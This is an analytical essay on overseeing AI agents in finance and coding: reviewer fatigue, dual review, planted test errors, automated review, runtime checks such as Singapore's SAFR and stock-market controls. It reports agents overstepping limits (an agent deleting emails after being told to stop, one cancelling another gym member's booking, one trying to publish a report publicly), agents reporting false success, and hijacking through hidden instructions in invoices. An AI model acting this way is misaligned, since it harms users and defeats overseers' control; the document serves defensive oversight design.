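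*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human overseers improved results when agents used websites with manipulative designs, such as default settings that favour the seller. The overseers succeeded mainly by being cautious, often stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated so hard on the agent that they noticed fewer of the manipulative designs, and they found the supervision tiring. A person who stops a task at the first sign of trouble doesn't have to work out what is wrong, which may be why this oversight worked better than looking for a defect in finished code. Stopping would be less useful with a purchasing agent, since it can leave an order half-finished.

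Experienced users seem to prefer this kind of oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share is above 40%. Over the same period, users interrupt more: in about 5% of turns when they are new and about 9% when they are experienced. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

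Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It may be right, but an interruption isn't necessarily a caught error. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The figures show that these users still pay attention, but don't measure how many harmful actions they miss.

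Some oversight happens before there is anything to approve. The developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) anticipated likely failures, changed the agent's settings to prevent them and revised its plan before it started work. Studies that count only approvals and refusals leave out this work, so they may understate how much people contribute.

### Why asking more often can catch less

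Anthropic argues from its February figures that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its August experiment supports the argument. A calculation for the retailer also shows how a stricter rule can backfire.

Suppose a reviewer checks the 40 daily payments that go to new or recently changed bank accounts, and on a very bad day ten of them are harmful. If the reviewer catches 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, they stop 1.7 of the ten on average. A manager then widens the trigger to 200 payments, which adds two more harmful ones to the queue. If the harmful payments are spread evenly through the queue and the catch rate falls to 5% after the first 50 requests, the reviewer now stops only about one of the 12, despite doing five times as many reviews.

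This happens because the extra payments are mostly safe, and they use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive. If harm were equally common among all payments, 200 reviews would stop nearly twice as many harmful payments as 50 reviews, though for four times the work. Widening a trigger is most likely to backfire when the original trigger already selects the riskiest actions. The testers' rates may not apply to people who check payments, so a deployer would need to measure the rates of its own reviewers.

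The earlier threshold formula assumes that the catch rate stays the same however many requests arrive. If a review costs $5 and one payment in 1,000 is harmful, the threshold is about $29,400 for a reviewer who catches 17% of harmful payments and $100,000 for one who catches 5%. If a company lowers its threshold to be safer and the extra requests tire its reviewers, many of the added reviews will cost more than they save.

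## Requirements on the reviewer, and automated review in place of people

Most people in these experiments had to review an agent while trying to finish a task with it. A rule can separate these two jobs, and it can also require evidence that the reviewer catches errors. In its June draft, the FSB said oversight is meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

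### What a rule can demand of the reviewer

The AI Act already requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose competent overseers, but it doesn't specify how to recognise one. A company could define competence as experience of the work, so that only someone who has processed invoices may approve an agent's payments. Reviewers lose this skill without practice, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that they regularly do the underlying task without AI. At the retailer, each reviewer might process 20 invoices by hand every Friday.

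A minimum time per decision is easy to evade, since a reviewer can leave a request open for two minutes and read something else. It is better to specify the steps, such as opening the purchase order and comparing the account number with the supplier's record. The company can then time a careful person doing them and set the workload limit accordingly. Time records are still useful as a warning. The same paper suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

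A reviewer with the authority to refuse is unlikely to use it if each refusal counts against them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would remove targets for the volume of work, and the FSB's draft suggests performance measures that reward good oversight decisions. A rule should also specify who can overrule a refusal, because a refusal has little effect if the buyer can resubmit the payment to a colleague who is more willing to approve it.

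Independence can mean separation from either of two groups. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi do not want approval to come from anyone who benefits from it, such as the buyer. The FSB's draft would assign monitoring of a deployed system to staff who did not design or develop it, because engineers may be slow to see faults in their own work. A programmer working alone with a coding agent cannot have either kind of separation.

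Rotation and enforced breaks limit fatigue. They can also expose fraud. American bank supervisors have long recommended that staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks of leave each year, because some frauds cannot continue while the person running them is away. A replacement reviewer may also question a supplier whom the usual reviewer has stopped noticing. But the replacement knows less about what is normal for that supplier, so very frequent rotation could lower the catch rate.

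Breaks, rotation and separation of roles keep working after a reviewer's judgement has slipped, unlike training people to notice their own tiredness. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw these measures largely from research on older automation and on how people use computers, but don't test them on people who oversee agents. A deployer should therefore treat them as sensible guesses and measure the results.

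### When a second reviewer helps

Article 14(5) of the AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces from a street camera against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The two-person rule in Article 14(5) doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. EU or national law can also waive it as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of the technology. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, allow one of the two people to be the system's operator. The rule doesn't require a second reviewer for an agent's payments, deletions or messages.

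Banks have long used dual authorisation, in which one employee enters a payment, another releases it, and the software prevents either from doing both. The FSB's draft lists dual authorisation as an alternative to approval by a person, so an agent that prepares a payment presumably doesn't count as one of the two employees.

The value of the second person depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things. If each reviewer has a catch rate of d and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a harmful payment is

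(1 − d)²

If each reviewer has a catch rate of 80%, adding a second, independent reviewer cuts the miss rate from 20% to 4%. At the 13.6% catch rate measured among Anthropic's testers, it cuts the miss rate only from 86% to 75%, so two reviewers this inattentive still miss far more than one who catches 80%.

If the misses are correlated, the chance becomes

(1 − d)² + ρ × d × (1 − d)

where ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. For two reviewers who each catch 80%, a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 12%. At a correlation of 1 it is 20%, and the company has paid for the second review without catching anything more.

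In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and instead sent them almost $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. All of them believed that ticking one box in the software would keep the loan principal inside the bank, when they needed to tick three. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved it too. Some of the lenders refused to return the money, and the bank spent two years in court before it won on appeal.

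A second reviewer can also make the first one less careful. If both relax because a colleague is also checking, and each one's catch rate drops from 80% to 55%, together they catch about 80% of harmful payments, the same as one attentive person. The Act's word "separately" is therefore worth copying. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's decision and should preferably use different evidence. For example, one could compare the invoice with the purchase order while the other phones the supplier.

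The earlier threshold formula also gives the payment size above which a second review is worth its cost. At $5 per review, with one harmful payment in 1,000 and a catch rate of 80%, one reviewer was worth the cost for payments above $6,250. A second reviewer can catch only what the first missed, which adds another 16% of harmful payments if their misses are independent. The threshold for a second review is then 5 / (0.001 × 0.16), or $31,250. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold doubles to $62,500. These figures support requiring two signatures only for the largest payments, as some companies do.

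### Planting errors in the approval queue

The FSB's draft suggests that firms investigate people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness unless someone knows how many of the recommendations were wrong.

A deployer can test whether reviewers notice problems by planting some. Airports test their security screeners this way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes the same test for people who oversee agents.

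At the retailer, software could add two false invoices a day to the 180 payments that one reviewer checks. Some might copy a regular supplier's layout but carry a different account number. The software must block payment of any false invoice the reviewer approves. After 50 working days, the reviewer has seen 100 planted errors. If they caught 80, their estimated catch rate is 80%, give or take eight percentage points. If only one payment in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer would take more than two years to see 100 real errors, and nobody would know about the ones they missed.

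Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence of a problem, because a reviewer who catches 80% of errors will miss one in five. Five misses in the last ten errors is a better trigger, because such a reviewer would miss that many in only about 3% of sets of ten.

The measured catch rate will probably be higher than the real one. Two planted errors in 180 payments make errors about 12 times as common as they would otherwise be, and people find common things more easily. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images and 30% of those that appeared in one image in 100. The planted errors also include only the tricks that someone at the company thought of. A reviewer who refused every payment would catch every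 planted error, so the test also has to count the good payments that reviewers refuse.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that scoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that reviewers will work towards the measure instead of its purpose. But the FSB wants firms to reward good oversight, which requires measuring it somehow. Using the scores to set workloads and breaks, but not to decide pay or discipline, would avoid the worst of these problems, though it would also weaken reviewers' incentive to do well.

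### Reviewing plans and the evidence behind them

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands, so reviewing whole plans is a promising way to reduce approval fatigue. But it is a useful control only if the approved plan is specific enough to limit what the agent does afterwards.

For example, the purchasing agent could submit a weekly list of suppliers, account numbers and maximum amounts, with every change since the previous week marked. If 12 entries out of 400 have changed, the reviewer can spend an hour on those 12. Payments that fit the list go ahead, and the reviewer checks the rest. The plan could also include alternatives, such as two suppliers for a large order, so that the reviewer has to choose instead of clicking "approve".

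The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large bank where people review at an even higher level. The bank's fraud detection system monitors more than 80 million signals a day. An agent proposes fraud detection rules, and analysts approve every new rule before it goes live. The system has helped to develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and to cut fraud losses by over 20% in half a year. These figures don't show how much the analysts' approval contributed, but the example shows that people can approve every rule in a system that makes too many decisions for them to read individually.

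Reviewers also need to know what the agent did after they approved its plan. The agent's own summary is a poor source, since agents sometimes report success when they have failed. The full log is more reliable, but it can run to hundreds of steps.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a tool that organises such logs. It splits the log into small pieces of evidence, links each piece to its source, and groups the pieces by what the user asked, what the agent did and what it reported back. Fixed rules do this without an AI model, so the tool can't invent an explanation. An AI monitor then reads the organised log and picks out decisions the user should verify.

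One test used 100 real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. Eight AI models had to identify the decision and point to the evidence for it. With the ordinary log, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 51% of sessions on average. With the organised log, the average was 56%, and all eight models improved. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third, where the organised log added about 11 percentage points.

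They also connected the tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, data reserved for checking a model had leaked into its training, which made the model look better than it was. Codex disclosed the leak when it worked with the tool but not when it worked without it. The tool also prompts a review when the agent changes its approach, at which point approval of the earlier plan is no longer informative.

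These gains are modest, and the monitors in the tests were AI models, so it is unknown whether the tool would help people catch more errors. The experience with Magentic-UI's clearer display is not encouraging. The tool's most plausible use is to show a reviewer which five of several hundred steps to read. But the reviewer then depends on software to choose those steps, and the best model in the test found no correct evidence in 39% of sessions.

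### The case for automated review

Anthropic lets software make most approval decisions. Automated review became the default on 14 August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. Users can still choose manual approval, and Claude Code returns to it automatically after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

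The main argument for automated review is that it performs better than human review. In Anthropic's experiment, the software blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, and it did equally well early and late in a session. It also responds in time to be useful. Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the automated review blocked it. A person approving their hundredth request of the day might have taken it for a routine upload.

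Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, has also tested the software, though at Anthropic's request, by attacking it with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour. After Anthropic made changes, the share of attacks the software missed fell from 12% to 7%. The share also fell for attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

A test by Trajectory Labs provides little evidence about how well automated review prevents hijacking. None of its 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded when automated review was on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the result.

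### The case against

The reviewing software may make the same mistakes as the agent. If a forged invoice deceives the agent's model, it may also deceive a similar model that checks the payment. This risk appears smaller when software is combined with people. In Anthropic's experiment, the software and the human testers both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, close to the 100 or so expected if their misses had been independent. The testers added little because they caught little, so an attentive person could add much more. The experiment did not test one AI model checking another, where shared training makes correlated errors more likely.

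Software errors also repeat. Tired employees miss different things, but a gap in a widely used automated reviewer affects every customer until the vendor fixes it. Agents may find such gaps without an attacker's help. Nannini and colleagues identify a risk that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, teaches agents to evade oversight. Reid and colleagues write that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last, so good test results now may not hold for later models.

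Anthropic makes both the agent and the reviewer, commissioned the tests, and benefits when customers interrupt the agent less. The FSB's draft says that evaluation and testing in financial firms must stay independent of the development team. A deployer can gain some of this independence by planting errors to test the software, as it would to test an employee, or by buying the reviewer from a different company.

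Finally, software can't be held accountable for a decision. A company can make an employee responsible for the automated reviewer, but that employee hasn't seen the payment that went wrong. Blaming them without giving them the power to change the software would create another liability sponge.

### Whether it can satisfy a duty of human oversight

Under the AI Act, software can't be the overseer of a high-risk system. Article 14 requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons. But neither article requires a person to check each action. A deployer could therefore argue that it complies if software reviews the actions and a competent employee supervises the software, sees what it blocks and can stop the agent. It is unclear how far regulators will accept this argument. Nannini and colleagues found that the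 EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, and the European standard on human oversight was still a confidential draft.

Other duties allow less automated review. Article 14(5) requires two people, so software can't replace either of them. When the GDPR entitles someone to human intervention in an automated decision, a second model's opinion doesn't suffice, because the decision is still automated.

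Financial standard-setters accept AI that checks AI but keep people responsible. The FSB wrote in its draft that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or performed by AI, and that institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even then. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, issued a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes it as non-binding and says it covers agents. According to The Asian Banker, IOSCO reported that some of its member authorities are experimenting with "AI as a judge", meaning AI that assesses other AI systems. These experiments don't establish that firms may replace a human reviewer with such AI.

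The disagreement is partly about the purpose of requiring human review. If the purpose is to stop harmful actions, a regulator should accept whichever reviewer catches more of them, and for routine commands that now seems to be software. If the purpose is to give a rejected job applicant a person who will listen and can change the result, it is irrelevant how many harmful actions software catches. When a law requires "human oversight" without stating its purpose, companies have an incentive to choose whichever interpretation costs them less.

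How a company combines automated and human review also matters. Suppose the retailer's software stops 89% of harmful payments, a reviewer catches 80%, and their misses are independent. If the reviewer sees only blocked payments and can release them, a harmful payment stays blocked only when both catch it, which happens 71% of the time and is worse than using the software alone. If either can stop a payment, the figure rises to about 98%, but the reviewer has to read every payment the software allows.

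That is practical only for a small number of serious actions. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it advises users to still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The retailer could require the reviewer to phone the supplier before releasing a blocked payment, so that a careless click can't override the software's block.

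## Checking an action against the rules before it runs

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to a real email inbox and told it to "confirm before acting". Yan recounts that the agent began deleting messages anyway and continued after Yue told it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to end it. According to Yue, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's working history to save space, and the original instruction was lost in the process.

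A language model receives its instructions as text, along with the rest of its input. It usually follows them, but nothing forces it to, even when the instruction is to stop. A runtime check is software outside the agent that compares each proposed action with the rules just before the action runs. It blocks any action that fails the comparison, regardless of what is in the model's input or has dropped out of it.

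### Four places for a limit

Suppose the retailer wants a person to approve every payment above $6,250. It can put that limit in the agent's instructions, in software between the agent and its tools, in the agent's credentials, or at the bank.

Instructions are the easiest option and can express rules that software can't test, such as "be polite to suppliers". They can also fail even when the rest of the system works. A model can lose an instruction, as Yue's agent did, or follow hidden text in an invoice that tells it to ignore the limit.

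Software between the agent and the tool checks the call itself. If the amount field contains 8,200, the software holds the payment, whatever reasons the agent gives. This works only if every payment has to pass through the software. If the agent also has a browser and a company card, it can pay on the supplier's website, where the software can detect only clicks.

The software also has to control what happens after approval. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs who tie each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account. Otherwise a reviewer could approve $8,200 for a known supplier and the agent could then send the money somewhere else.

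A credential is the key or token an agent uses to log in to another system. *AI Agent Banking Security*, by the banking company Meow, describes giving each agent its own. The bill-paying agent can read accounts and make transfers, the invoicing agent can read them and issue invoices, and the bookkeeping agent can only read them. Someone who hijacks the bookkeeping agent can't use it to move money, and the customer can revoke its access without stopping the others. Meow is describing its own product, but separate credentials are a sensible precaution with any provider.

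Such permissions are coarse, because an agent allowed to make transfers can make bad ones as well as good ones. The retailer could deny the agent the credential that releases payments, much as the FSB's draft suggested, but then a person or a separate program would have to release every payment.

The last place to check an action is the system that receives the request. SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a commentary on the security of financial systems, describes a man in Melbourne who asked his OpenClaw agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the spot of the member ahead of him. He moved from fourth to third, and the agent couldn't undo the cancellation.

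The agent also got around the gym's limit on how far ahead members could book. The gym's server accepted later dates than the booking page offered, which people using the page had presumably never noticed. For the same reason, the commentary recommends that brokers' servers reject orders above a customer's limit, instead of relying on the order screen to block them.

A limit at the bank works for any agent, including a hijacked one, and the agent's owner can't switch it off by accident. But the bank sees only an account and an amount, so it can't tell whether the goods arrived or whether the invoice matches a purchase order. In general, limits further from the agent are harder to get round but can use less information. The retailer therefore needs both the bank's hard cap and its own software, which can look up the purchase order.

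### How often software misreads a tool

A runtime check on payments can compare two numbers. A rule such as "never delete anything" is harder to enforce because the software must first identify which tools delete things, and a tool's name may not show whether it does.

Yan, whose experiment on users' permission rules appears above, also built and tested software that sits between an agent and its tools to enforce such rules. A language model reads each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, then labels the tool by what it can do, such as read, send, spend or delete. The software stores the label and applies the user's rule whenever the agent calls the tool. If several rules apply, it uses the strictest, and if the model can't label a tool confidently, it refers the tool to the user.

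To test the labels, three people independently classified 120 tools, which Yan had picked to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. On the 100 tools not used to refine the model's instructions, the model got the main action right 90% of the time and the complete set of actions 69% of the time.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. It didn't help more because the model's wrong answers usually had high confidence scores. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

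The model's action labels also varied between runs. When Yan had it classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five of them did not get the same label every time. Ten clear tools did.

These figures probably overstate the error rate for everyday tools, since the test set was deliberately hard. But every description in the test was honest, and anyone can publish a tool with a misleading description. Yan concludes that the software is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

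A 14% miss rate per tool is also more serious because the mistakes persist. If the retailer connects its agent to 50 tools and seven of them can delete something, the software will miss an average of about one of the seven. Since it stores the label, it will allow every deletion through that tool until somebody notices the mistake.

A fairly easy remedy is to have a person label the tools once, which takes an afternoon for 50 tools, and have software refuse any tool without a label. The three people in Yan's test agreed closely with one another, and labelling a short list once avoids the fatigue that makes people unreliable at approving hundreds of prompts. Labelling doesn't help with general-purpose tools such as a browser. People who read only a tool's description would also be misled by a dishonest one, so the retailer should try out each tool in a sandbox before trusting its label.

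### Singapore's white paper on runtime checks

The most detailed official description of runtime checks is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper published on 3 July 2026 by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. SAFR covers agents that pay, trade, approve credit or settle claims themselves, not those that only make recommendations.

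Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance* quotes the white paper as saying that the volume and speed of agents' decisions make traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible". This is plainly true of an agent that trades many times a second, though perhaps not of the retailer's agent.

SAFR places a checkpoint between the agent's decision and its execution. The agent's proposal travels through it in what the white paper calls a governance envelope, a record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a law firm's summary, describes four components:

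- Agent identity: software matches the request to a registered agent before it evaluates anything else.
- Controls repository: this is the institution's rulebook, drawn from its own policies, regulation, product rules and the mandates that users have given.
- Disposition engine: software tests the proposed action against the relevant rules and decides what happens to it.
- Audit log: every decision goes into a record to which the institution can add but which nobody can alter unnoticed.

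The disposition engine can let an action run, let it run but flag it for someone to look at, hold it until a person decides, or deny it. Flagging an action means auditing it later, so if nobody reads the flags, the result is the same as letting the action run without one.

The engine chooses between these answers based on whether the action is reversible, how much money is at stake, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, points out that a company can't tell whether an action is unusual unless it has tracked the agent's past behaviour.

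Boksic also explains that the rulebook contains two kinds of control. Spending limits and authorisation checks give definite answers, while controls specific to AI, such as checking whether the evidence for an action is good enough, often give only a probability. Probabilistic controls can be wrong in the same ways as Yan's labels, so a company should prefer definite ones wherever the rule allows it.

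Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. Under native integration, the agent itself writes the record before each action. Under the gateway model, software intercepts an existing agent's outgoing calls. The choice matters because a deceived agent can write a false record. Boksic reports that the white paper warns of an attack in which planted text leads an agent to invent a consistent history.

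Boksic recommends keeping an independent record of software traffic. Treblle, the company Boksic writes for, sells such records, but the advice is still good because a gateway can record the account number actually sent to the bank, while only the agent can supply its reason for sending it. The safest arrangement compares the two.

### One payment, from proposal to bank

The retailer could apply this design to the invoice fraud described earlier. A thief posing as a packaging supplier has emailed new bank details, and the agent has updated the supplier's record. Nine days later, at ten in the morning, the agent proposes to pay the supplier's usual $4,000 invoice.

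The agent's record contains the action (pay $4,000 to a given account), the reason (the invoice matches a purchase order) and the steps the agent took, such as reading the invoice and looking up the order. The software first confirms that the request comes from the registered purchasing agent. If the company's marketing agent had sent it, the check would stop at this step.

Next the software looks up the rules. The amount is within the monthly budget and below the $6,250 threshold, but the retailer also requires a hold on any payment to an account whose details changed in the past 30 days, so the software returns "hold". A $40 order of printer paper would have run, a $900 invoice at twice the supplier's usual amount might have run with a flag, and a payment to an account that the bank had reported for fraud would have failed.

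While the payment waits, the software should set aside the money for it. In its design for agents in financial markets, *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) has the software obtain a quote, reserve what the transaction needs, confirm the reservation and then authorise the action a final time before it runs. At the retailer, the reservation would stop the agent from spending the same $4,000 elsewhere in the meantime. The final authorisation catches changes during the wait, such as the supplier cancelling the order.

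The reviewer sees that the bank details are new, phones the supplier on a number already on file and refuses the payment. If the reviewer had approved it, the software would have released only that amount, and only to that account. Either way, the log records the request, the rules applied, the decision and the time each stage took. Afterwards, the software compares the bank statement with what should have happened according to the log.

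If the reviewer never answers, a badly built system may leave the payment pending indefinitely. According to the white paper, escalation today usually means "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. The retailer can set a deadline and a default in its rulebook. For example, the software could pass an unanswered request to a deputy at three o'clock. If the deputy hasn't answered by five, the request expires, the software sends nothing to the bank, and it logs that nobody decided.

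If the request expires without an answer, the payment is refused by default, which IMDA also recommends. But the agent may still try to pay the invoice another way, such as with the company card or in two payments of $2,000. The hold therefore has to cover the invoice and the supplier across every tool that can spend money. A draft posted at the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes this approach. It would bar an agent from moving on while a person's decision is pending, and it would give the person options beyond yes or no, including approval with constraints, redirection and deferral. The draft has not been adopted as a standard.

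A default doesn't make up for missing staff. If 40 payments a day need a decision and the reviewer is ill for five working days with no deputy, 200 payments will expire. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours on the day the reviewer returns, and calls from angry suppliers would add pressure to rush.

The arrangement depended on one rule about changed bank details. Without that rule, the same $4,000 payment would have passed every check, and the log would have recorded the theft as authorised.

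### No bank has to follow SAFR

Companies can adapt SAFR to their own systems, and MAS doesn't run it as a service. SAFR is not supervisory guidance, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it creates no regulatory or supervisory expectations and does not anticipate what future guidance will say.

Another law firm still expects SAFR to become less voluntary in practice. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* notes that earlier MAS projects on AI, starting with its 2018 principles on fairness and ethics, began as voluntary work with industry and now shape MAS's conversations with the firms it supervises. The paper advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. This forecast comes from lawyers who advise such firms, but the earlier projects did follow that pattern. PYMNTS reports that MAS also confirmed to parliament on 5 August that agents fall under its broader guidelines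 on AI risk, which were then still being finalised as principles instead of technical rules.

Even if a bank adopts SAFR in full, outsiders may be unable to see what limits apply to its agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that runtime controls alone enforce limits that no outside party can inspect. It proposes that banks publish a profile for each deployed agent, stating what the agent may do and how well the bank has tested this. At present, a supplier who wants to know whether the retailer's agent can agree to a price would have to ask the agent.

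### Limits on automated trading

Stock markets have required runtime checks for well over a decade. Trading programs send orders far faster than people can approve them, and a faulty program can lose a very large sum before anyone notices.

In the United States, the main rule is Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. It is binding law for brokers who trade on an exchange or let customers trade there through them. The rule ended naked access, in which some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name without checking them.

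A broker must now have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they look like duplicates. These checks have to cover single orders or orders placed over a short period, so a stream of small orders can also count as an error. With narrow exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer's own software can't replace them, however good it is. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

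The SEC set no numbers. The limits have to be "appropriate", and each broker works out what that means for each customer.

The European Union's MiFID II, a law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. Technical standards under it require firms that trade by algorithm to set price collars, which reject orders too far from the current market price. Firms must also cap the value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send to the exchange. They must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every market.

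Two further requirements resemble the approval rules in earlier sections. After a strategy has executed a preset number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If a firm wants to send an order that its own controls have blocked, it may do so only for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances, after the risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

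Both the trader in charge of a trading algorithm and an independent risk function must also monitor it while it sends orders, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. This is live monitoring by dedicated staff, which few companies provide for an agent that handles invoices.

A control that only warns about an order, instead of blocking it, can let a mistake through, as happened at Citigroup in London. In May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm that began to sell it in slices and had sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had received a pop-up with 711 warnings but could dismiss it without scrolling down to read them all. UK regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024, partly because it had no hard block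 that would have rejected the whole basket.

The automatic block stopped more than half of an absurd order, while the warning to a human stopped none of it. This is one case, but it is consistent with how Anthropic's testers handled dangerous commands.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Market Access Rule was already in force. The SEC explained what went wrong in its order of October 2013.

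Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that routed its orders. A technician missed one, and nobody checked. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. On the server the technician missed, the switch still turned on Power Peg.

The router was supposed to split each customer order into smaller ones and stop when the order was complete. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete. When the market opened, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and sent smaller ones continuously. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

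These trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a size limit on single orders would have let practically all of them through. Only a limit on the total could have stopped them. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but no software enforced it. Staff watched positions on a screen that gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the losses began, Knight had no procedure for responding. Its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

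Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days, and a rival bought it the following year. Knight settled the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule for $12 million, under 3% of what it had lost. The fine mattered little to Knight compared with that loss, so the rule probably deters mainly firms whose weak controls an inspector could find before those controls fail, and brokers whose customers could cause losses for others.

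The case also shows that a rule requiring runtime checks doesn't ensure that they run. Knight had a limit, people watching and automatic messages, but none of them could stop an order. A deployer can check its own agent's payment limit in a few minutes by sending a payment above it in a test environment and seeing whether it goes through.

### The CFTC's change of course

US futures markets have a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In November 2015 it proposed a detailed rule, Regulation Automated Trading, which it later abandoned. The rule would have required trading firms, the clearing firms that guarantee their trades, and exchanges to each have their own risk controls, including caps on order size and on the number of messages. Some firms that traded only for themselves would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. Trading firms would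 also have had to keep their source code available to officials without a subpoena.

The demand for source code drew the strongest objections, since a trading firm's code is its main asset. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016, for instance by reducing three layers of control to two, but withdrew it in June 2020. That December it adopted three broad principles instead. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruption from electronic trading. They must run their own checks on every electronic order before it trades. They must also promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

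The argument for the change was that exchanges and firms had already built many of the controls themselves and that a detailed rule would soon be out of date. The argument against it is that a requirement for "reasonably designed" controls is hard to enforce until something goes wrong, and that the principles bind exchanges but don't directly bind the firms whose software sends the orders.

Regulators of agents face the same choice, and the FSB and MAS have so far chosen principles. They could instead take a middle course, as the SEC and the EU do in their trading rules, which specify which controls a firm must have and who must control them but let the firm set the size of each limit. This approach has lasted better than the CFTC's detailed proposal, and it gave the SEC specific requirements to enforce against Knight. A rule for purchasing agents could similarly require that software enforce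 a limit on cumulative spending and that a purchase held for approval be refused if nobody approves it in time, while letting the firm set the spending limit and the length of the hold.

### What carries over to agents

The most useful lesson from trading is that the control must be outside the program it restrains and managed by whoever is responsible for the loss. This lesson applies to agents unchanged, as does the need for a limit on totals that stops the program automatically.

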